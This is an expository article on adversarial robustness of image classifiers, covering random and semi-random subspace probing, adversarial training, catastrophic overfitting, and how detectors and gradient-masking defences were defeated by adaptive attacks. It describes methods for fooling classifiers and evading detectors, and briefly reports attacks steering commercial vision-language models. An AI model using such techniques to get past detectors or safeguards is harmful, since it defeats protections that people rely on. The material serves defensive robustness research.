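# Attack-agnostic probing of adversarial robustness with random perturbations

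## Adversarial examples and distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model with an algorithm that searches for a harmful alteration and recording how often the search succeeds. In random probing, the tester instead perturbs an input at random and infers from the model's responses how robust the model is, or whether someone has already tampered with the input. Such a method is attack-agnostic if its builders used no examples from any particular attack and made no assumptions about one.

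### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes d numbers as input, outputs one score per class, and predicts the class with the largest score. For the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, d is 3,072, because each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) write the classifier as a function f from d input values to L class scores. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

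An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each input value of a panda photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two images look the same to a person. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints them, the confidence of the classifier, GoogLeNet, was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) got commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe content the attacker chose in up to 97% of attempts.

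Goodfellow and colleagues chose the change using the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error measure rises as each input value rises. They moved every value up or down by the same amount ε, according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each of d input values by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × d, so the shift grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than ε.

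Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their expected effect on the score is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%, while training on random noise with the same limit per pixel left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Random perturbations take little compute and don't assume any attack, but a typical one is far less harmful than the worst one of the same size.

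### Size, distance, access and cost

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.007 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.007 and an l2 norm of about 0.39, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

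The adversarial distance of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the predicted class of } x + r \text{ differs from that of } x.$$

The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction on x is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Some papers require the perturbed input to be misclassified instead. The two definitions agree if the model classifies x correctly.

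A threat model states what an attacker can know and change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals (any wrong class, or one in particular), capabilities (often a cap on the l2 or l-infinity size of the change) and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. Black-box access covers several weaker cases, in which the attacker may be able to send inputs and see all the scores or only the winning label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a credible threat model to grant at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and permission to query the model.

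A query is one run of the model on one input. Computing a gradient takes an additional backward pass, which is worth counting separately because many random probes need no gradients. Some published totals combine the two. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts both forward and backward passes as queries, and by that count AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, uses up to 7,566.

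### Limits from above and from below

If an attack flips a model's prediction by changing an image by 0.5 in the l2 norm, the adversarial distance for that image is at most 0.5. A smaller change may also flip the prediction, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. Scionis and colleagues note that different search algorithms, or even different settings of one algorithm, can return different distances for the same image.

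A failed attack gives no upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, studied the standard iterative attack, which repeats the gradient-sign step many times and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the permitted size. Against an undefended classifier, the attack succeeded on the median image after three steps. Some images take thousands of steps, so an evaluator who stops at 1,000 will count an image as robust even if the attack would have succeeded at step 1,500. Running more steps does not always help, because with a fixed step size the attack often ends up cycling between the same few points on the edge of the permitted region. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when it starts to cycle, since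 it can never succeed from there, but a different attack might still succeed on the same image.

Some models also defeat attacks through gradient masking, which makes their gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. An attack can only overestimate it. Scionis and colleagues note that a high estimate may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation does not distinguish the two. One defence had held earlier attacks to a 0.5% success rate, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

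A guarantee therefore requires a proof that no perturbation smaller than some radius changes the prediction. This radius, called a certified radius, is a lower limit on the adversarial distance. Computing the distance exactly would make both the upper and lower limits unnecessary, but *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Provers often solve an easier, relaxed version whose answer may underestimate the distance but never overestimates it.

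Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied whether some groups of inputs lie nearer the decision boundary than others. They used attacks to find upper limits on the distance and randomized smoothing, a method based on the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, to find lower limits. For any one image, the true distance lies between the two limits. A proof of robustness covers only the inputs that were checked, and Carlini and colleagues stress that it gives no assurance about others.

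### Four quantities on one picture

A single drawing can show all the quantities that random probes estimate. Each input has only two values, so it is a point on the page, and the decision boundary is a straight vertical line. A clean input x lies one unit to the left of the line. The model classifies every point on the left correctly and every point on the right incorrectly.

The adversarial distance is 1, in the horizontal direction. For any linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses as a test case.

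Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to random noise as the distance from x to the boundary along a line through x at a random angle, followed in both directions. If the boundary is a vertical line at distance 1 from x, this distance is 1.41 for a line at 45 degrees from the horizontal and 2 at 60 degrees, and a vertical line never reaches the boundary. Half of all random lines give more than 1.41 and none gives less than 1, so the distance along a random direction is another upper limit on the shortest distance. When the number of input values, d, is in the thousands instead of two, nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and the ratio of this distance to the shortest one grows roughly as the square root of d.

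A tester can measure the distance from an input x to the decision boundary along a given line without gradients, using binary search. The tester finds a misclassified point on the line, queries the midpoint between it and x, keeps the half whose endpoints the model classifies differently, and repeats. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. If a curved boundary crosses the line several times, the search may find a crossing that is not the nearest to x.

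The noise error rate is the share of random perturbations that the model misclassifies. If the boundary is a straight line at distance 1 from x, one third of a circle of radius 2 around x lies beyond it, and no part of a circle with radius below 1 does. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the rate more generally as the probability that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right class when the perturbed input is drawn from a chosen noise distribution.

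If the decision boundary is straight, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains for Gaussian noise. For example, if noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both values of x, the model errs on about 2.3% of the noisy copies. A normal distribution has about 2.3% of its mass more than two standard deviations from the mean on one side, so the boundary is two standard deviations from x, a distance of 1. This calculation doesn't require searching for the nearest error, but it gives only an estimate if the boundary is curved.

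Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, fix a tolerable error rate and find the largest circle of random perturbations for which the model does not exceed that rate. The circle's radius cannot be smaller than the adversarial distance, because a smaller circle does not reach the decision boundary.

In the drawing, the error region fills a third of the circle, so random samples hit it easily. A real model's error region may take up only a tiny fraction of the noise, and sampling can then miss it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure. Observing no errors is therefore weak evidence that none lie nearby.

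Any certified radius in the drawing must be 1 or less. A radius of 0.7 is correct but loose, and a radius of 1.2 is wrong. For a linear classifier, the bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* equals the true distance.

Real boundaries are curved, and the more they curve, the less reliable the drawing is. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they used an attack to find the direction in which the boundary is closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They then drew random directions within the space spanned by these directions and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions to the space, with most of the growth in the first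 few. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with the correct labels, moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. Because an attack chose these subspaces, they represent a model's weak spots and reveal little about a typical random slice. The results do suggest that errors near an image fill broad continuous regions, which random sampling can hit.

### Measuring a model and screening an input

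A random probe can serve two purposes, one of which is measuring robustness. The tester starts from a clean input whose correct label is known, perturbs it, and estimates one of the quantities above. The main risk is that the sampled perturbations miss the worst one, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

A detector has to decide, without the correct label, whether an input of unknown origin has been attacked. The input may already be on the wrong side of the boundary. In the drawing, if an attacker moves x to the right by 1.05, just past the line, random perturbations of length 0.5 carry about 47% of copies back across. The same perturbations around the clean x change no predictions. An unstable prediction is therefore a warning sign, though predictions are also unstable for clean inputs near the boundary. A detector can be useful even on a model that is not robust at all.

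### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

Whether the warning sign still appears depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three cases. A zero-knowledge adversary, more commonly called an oblivious attacker, attacks the model without knowing that a detector is in place. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both the model and the detector. The third adversary knows the type of detector and its training procedure but has no access to the trained detector. An adaptive attacker is anyone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

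Whether an attacker knows about a defence is separate from whether they have white-box or black-box access. An oblivious attacker may have every parameter of the classifier, and a black-box attacker may know that a defence is running. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) makes this point against papers that claimed white-box security based on oblivious attacks. Resisting an oblivious attacker is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner test this first because a detector that fails will also fail the harder tests. They then evaded all ten detectors they studied with attacks tailored to each.

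The adaptive attack is easy in the drawing. The attacker moves x by 1.6 instead of 1.05, which puts the input 0.6 beyond the line, so no perturbation of length 0.5 can bring it back. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, which makes the wrong class win by a chosen margin. The detector still helps because the attacker needs a larger change. If the threat model caps the change at 1.2, the attack fails, but if the cap is 2, the detector gives no protection.

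This imaginary detector was not tuned to a known attack, and if its threshold were set from clean inputs alone, it would be fully attack-agnostic. That describes how the detector is built, so separate evidence is needed to show that it withstands an adaptive attacker who has studied it. Randomness alone does not make it robust to such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept noise drawn afresh for each input as a legitimate secret, but only if the attacker is assumed to know the distribution it comes from. The attacker in the drawing needed to know only the noise's length.

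## Defences fitted to a single attack

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers proposed many defences that stopped the attacks they were tested on but then failed against a stronger one. Some trained the classifier on examples from one attack, others trained a detector on such examples, and others made the model's gradients useless to the attacker. All three kinds of defence can still fail this way, though researchers now know how to test for it.

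### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest error when every training image carries its worst permitted perturbation. Finding that perturbation exactly is too expensive, so the trainer substitutes an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used their single gradient-sign step, now called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\right)$$

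Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on image x with correct label y, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this step would give the worst perturbation exactly. A real network's loss is not linear, so the step can miss it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, gets closer by repeating the step. Training against N-step PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

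Training on a single-step attack saves computation but can leave a classifier vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255, then attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points. The classifier labelled 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD drops to zero suddenly, partway through training.

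Moving each image to a random point within the permitted range before taking the gradient step prevented the collapse and gave 44.01% accuracy under PGD. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought the collapse back. Training against seven-step PGD reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already explained how a model can reach low error in one-step adversarial training without becoming robust. The error is low if no harmful perturbation exists near the image, but also if harmful perturbations exist and the single step no longer finds them. In the second case, the one-step examples computed on the model are so weak that even undefended models classify them easily.

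*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, because the linear approximation behind the single step is more accurate over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues had suspected that it helped by giving the model more varied examples, but the 2020 paper found that variety is not crucial. It also found that the collapse returns at larger values of ε, even with a random start.

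One-step training is now competitive, but only with safeguards. On a benchmark of 256 object categories, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) still found near-zero PGD accuracy after FGSM training from scratch. Fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained model at the same ε avoided this collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods on the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack, and only because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy. The best one-step methods reached about 50% in well under half the training time of the best multi-step method, which scored 50.49%.

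Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, and most of the drop took 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy on clean images rose and the training attack kept failing, so the usual training statistics did not show the collapse. The collapsed model had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD.

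Pan's fix keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves, and resets the model to it when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Four CIFAR-10 runs finished without a collapse, with 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas half the runs without the reset collapsed. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails on plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. It works only because Pan tests the model after every pass with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

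### Detectors trained on known attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to separate clean images from attacked ones. The others used statistical tests, principal component analysis (which re-expresses an image along the directions in which the data vary most), blurring or randomness.

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors against an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know a detector is in use. This attacker used a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector had caught 80% of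 an older attack's examples with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% of the new attack's examples and flagged 40% of clean images, even after training on that attack.

Some apparent successes came from properties of the dataset. One detector looked for unusual values in the last principal components of an image. It worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the border pixels of a clean digit are almost always exactly zero and an attack tends to change them. The difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

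Training the detector on the strong attack did help against oblivious attackers on MNIST, where two detectors caught about 98% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated these detectors with an adaptive attack. For a problem with ten classes, they built a combined function with eleven outputs, in which the eleventh is the largest whenever the detector flags the image. They then ran their ordinary attack on this function, aiming for a wrong class among the first ten. The attack succeeded every time, and the average l2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. An attacker without access to the trained detector could build a substitute from separate data, and 98% of the examples that fooled one such substitute also fooled the real model.

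Designers now test detectors on attacks not used in training and on attacks that take the detector into account. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ, and reports substantial gains over earlier detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD examples alone and reports strong detection of four other attacks. Those results come from attacks that ignore the detector, so the paper also tests detector-aware attacks, as do *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (2026).

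### Defences that masked their gradients

Gradient masking can also be a side effect of how a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masking. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Each attack was designed around the reason the defence's gradient was unusable. Some defences process the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as it is but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of that operation. Other defences randomise the image or the network, so the gradient from one random draw is misleading, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A few defences run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, which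 makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

| Defence | Test data | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values ("thermometer encoding") | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
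| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Restoring the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding the thermometer encoding weakened the defence. In the encoding's original evaluation, examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. This was already a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it.

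*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other warning signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that fail even with no limit on the perturbation. Another is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points around an image finds an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none. Random probes can therefore expose masking, but masking may mislead a probe that samples gradients, which is an objection to the CLEVER score.

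Masking is still common. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. One resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used approximated gradients. Another kept most of its accuracy under all these attacks. Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some models trained on voting data were so confident that their gradients were rounded to exactly zero, and a modified loss function avoided this. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review with a testing tool, describes two more findings from 2025. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings.

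### Facing attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training against PGD has held up against years of stronger attacks, but its protection is specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against l2 perturbations. Its accuracy was 91% on clean images, 75% under an l2 attack of size 0.5, and 54% under an l-infinity attack of size 0.025.

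Part of that drop comes from the choice of perturbation sizes. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.025 gives an l2 norm of about 1.39, nearly three times the size of the l2 attack. But the l-infinity attack took only five steps, and more steps might have lowered the 54% further. A model trained against l-infinity perturbations had almost the same accuracy under both attacks, 68% for l-infinity and 66% for l2. So how much accuracy a model loses on an unseen attack depends heavily on which attack it was trained against.

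Defences are weaker against kinds of attack they were not trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added four new attacks to the usual ones and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). In the worst case, no defence did better than random guessing, though this is a severe test because the strongest setting of the most harmful attack determines the result.

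In Talluri's 2026 measurements on leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness across several norms was 23.5 percentage points below the average. Scionis and colleagues also found that changing only the l2 limit on perturbation size moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

Not every defence shows this gap. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans the image before classification and was tuned only on l-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10 it kept 65.11% accuracy under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, and 73.57% under l2 attacks. These figures depend on how well the test attacks handled the cleaning step, since similar defences failed once attackers corrected their gradients.

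### The argument for attack-agnostic methods

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, call detection an open-set problem, meaning that a detector will face kinds of input that were not available when it was built. Even if a threat model caps the size of a perturbation, an attacker has many ways to choose one within the cap. Training a detector to separate clean images from one attack's examples treats the problem as closed and biases the detector toward that attack. Drenkow and colleagues therefore calibrate their detector on clean images only.

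Robustness scores can also depend on the attack used to measure them, and *RoBIC* (2021) describes removing this dependence as a basic difficulty. Ideally, the tester would know the worst possible attack on each model. Some benchmarks instead run 11 attacks on every image, which takes a lot of computation and still leaves the score dependent on how good those attacks are. RoBIC uses a few fast attacks that come close to their best result within a limited amount of computation. A score that uses no attack would avoid this dependence, but it would still need to track the true adversarial distance.

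A method fitted to no attack can still be useless against all of them. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested modelled how the network represents clean training images and flagged any input that looked unlikely. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example was more likely than the original image under this model 80% of the time. A general statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same source also failed on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images in each set. Neither method was biased toward a known attack, but the property each one measured did not separate attacked images from clean ones.

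Such methods also have to withstand adaptive attackers. Drenkow and colleagues expect their decision rule to be more robust to many powerful attacks because it has no gradient. Several of the defences broken in 2018 also had no gradient, and a smooth approximation was enough to get past them. The most robust of the ten detectors from 2017 switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the prediction changed. Carlini and Wagner still fooled it 98% of the time on MNIST by optimising against many random settings at once.

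## Searching for an error inside a random subspace

Sampling perturbations at random needs no attack but almost never finds the worst perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2016. The tester searches a random low-dimensional subspace of the input space for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, then uses its length to estimate the adversarial distance.

The tester first draws m random directions in the d-dimensional input space. These directions span an m-dimensional subspace, so m numbers specify any perturbation inside it. The tester then looks for the shortest perturbation in the subspace that changes the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues call this perturbation semi-random because it is the worst case within a randomly chosen subspace. Finally, the tester multiplies the perturbation's length by the square root of m/d. If m is 1, the subspace is a line and a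 binary search along it is enough. If m equals d, the method is an ordinary attack on the whole input.

### Why the distance grows as the square root of d/m

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ρ from the input x. Let n be the direction from x straight to the boundary, with length 1. A perturbation reaches the boundary once its component along n equals ρ. Inside a subspace S, the fastest way there is along the shadow of n on S, which is its orthogonal projection. If the shadow has length s, each unit of movement along it brings the input closer by s, so the distance within the subspace is

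$$\rho_S = \frac{\rho}{s}.$$

The typical length of the shadow follows from a symmetry. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector onto the first m coordinates. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The first m of them therefore add up to m/d on average. The shadow's length is about √(m/d), and

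$$\rho_S \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho.$$

For CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and a subspace of m = 48 dimensions, the nearest error in the subspace is about √(d/m) = 8 times as far away as the nearest error overall. If the search finds an error at distance 2, the estimated adversarial distance is 0.25. Along a single random line, the factor is about 55. With only 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, and a perturbation 10 times as large as the smallest adversarial one may still be too small for a person to notice.

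The subspace has to be random for this to work. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert point out in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) that if a subspace is perpendicular to the model's gradient, moving within it brings the input no closer to the boundary. A subspace picked by hand, such as the pixels in one corner, could be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but a random subspace of reasonable size almost never is.

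### How far a single draw can stray

The square-root relation describes a typical draw. Fawzi and colleagues' first theorem limits how far one draw can depart from it when every boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. For a classifier with L classes and any chosen δ above zero,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho \;\le\; \rho_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\rho$$

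with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. With t standing for ln(1/δ)/m, the two constants are

$$\zeta_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\sqrt{t} + 2t}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \frac{1}{\max\left(e^{-1-2t},\; 1-\sqrt{2-2e^{-2t}}\right)}.$$

Both constants depend on m and δ but not on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. With ten classes and δ = 0.001, the probability is at least 97.8%. The table gives the ranges for CIFAR-10 as multiples of the predicted ratio. The last column gives the range that contains 97.8% of draws for a single flat boundary, calculated directly from the distribution of the shadow's length.

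| m | Predicted ratio √(d/m) | Range under the theorem | Range for one flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | 0.22 to 1,650 | 0.39 to 73 |
| 48 | 8.0 | 0.70 to 1.85 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 0.85 to 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.11 |

A single random line is a poor probe. If the boundary is perfectly flat, the average distance to it along a random line is infinite, so a test that uses lines should report the median. In a random subspace of 48 dimensions, most draws give a distance within about 30% of the prediction. The theorem gives a wider range because its proof uses simple inequalities that hold for every subspace dimension m.

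### Curved boundaries

Real decision boundaries are curved, and the error this causes in the relation grows quickly as m shrinks. To reach the boundary inside a subspace, the perturbation must move sideways by about √(d/m) times the adversarial distance ρ. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about the square of that sideways distance divided by 2R. This departure is about ρd/(2mR) as a fraction of ρ, so the relation holds only if ρ/R is small compared with m/d.

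Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the point and fits entirely on one side, do the same for the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The condition is

$$\kappa\,\rho_k \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

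where ρₖ is the distance from x to the boundary with class k. Only classes whose boundaries are near enough to matter must meet it. If they do, the bounds of the first theorem still hold after multiplying the lower one by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45, with probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. For CIFAR-10 with m = 48 and δ = 0.001, the range widens to between 0.61 and 2.68 times the prediction, with probability above 95.2%.

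With the same numbers, the condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius about 1,100 times the adversarial distance. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, an undefended CIFAR-10 network typically had an adversarial distance between 0.1 and 0.25. Even at 0.1, the radius would have to be about 110, twice the diagonal of the cube that contains every valid CIFAR-10 image. With m = 250, a radius of about 91 times the adversarial distance is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the square-root relation may hold for networks that fail it.

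Because κ is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary near random test images instead of measuring it. Each slice contained the shortest adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked nearly flat except at corners where the boundaries with two different classes met. These corners do not violate the condition, which applies to each pair of classes separately. But a few slices cannot rule out a sharp bend elsewhere, and κ depends on the worst point of the whole boundary.

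### Results on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on four networks, using 1,000 random images for each network and a new random subspace for each image. They divided the subspace distance by the adversarial distance and multiplied the result by √(m/d), so a value of 1 means the prediction was exact. The four included LeNet, a small early network, and two VGG networks that classify the larger ImageNet photographs, for which d is about 150,000.

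| Network (data) | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

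The averages stay within 10% of the prediction even when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. The standard deviations have different causes in different rows. For MNIST, 1% of the dimensions is about 8, and the random choice of subspace alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3. For ImageNet, 1% is about 1,500 dimensions, and the random choice alone would produce about 0.02. Most of VGG-19's 0.08 must therefore come from something else, such as curvature or an imperfect search.

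The adversarial distance in this test is also an estimate. Fawzi and colleagues found both distances with a method similar to DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and moves to the estimated boundary. If the search overestimated both distances by 20%, the ratio would still be 1. The table is good evidence for the relation between the two distances but weaker evidence that either is correct.

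Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the same relation through attack success rates. They ran PGD inside random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and recorded how often it succeeded at each perturbation size. Each subspace dimension gave a different curve, but multiplying the perturbation's l2 size by √(m/d) made the curves nearly coincide, so the relation describes whole test sets as well as averages.

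For the l-infinity norm the factor is m/d without the square root. If an attacker can change only 48 randomly chosen values of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change must be about 64 times as big as when all 3,072 values can change. Every value can move by the full amount under this norm, so the attacker's effect on the score is proportional to the number of values available. A tester who applies the square-root factor to l-infinity distances would overestimate the adversarial distance eightfold in this example.

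Purely random perturbations should rarely cause errors at sizes where a semi-random search succeeds. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports this for CIFAR-10 networks that separate two classes. The experiment tested 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image on which an attack had succeeded. When the random perturbations were up to twice as large as the smallest known adversarial perturbation, at most 0.36% of the images had any misclassified copies. Random perturbations five times as large as the adversarial one still mostly failed. If the decision boundary were flat, a typical random line in the 3,072-dimensional input space would cross it at about 55 times the smallest adversarial distance.

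### Queries and the search inside the subspace

When the model's gradients are unavailable, searching in the subspace takes far fewer queries. A tester can estimate a gradient by finite differences, changing the input slightly along one direction at a time and recording how the scores change. Each step takes d + 1 queries in the full space, one for the current point and one for each input value, but only m + 1 in the subspace. For CIFAR-10 with m = 48, that is 49 queries instead of 3,073, and a 50-step search takes 2,450 queries instead of about 154,000. The tester needs to see the model's scores, because such a small change rarely alters the predicted label.

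Query-based attacks already reduce the search in the same way. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, which changes randomly chosen coordinates of an image. On ImageNet, it succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates.

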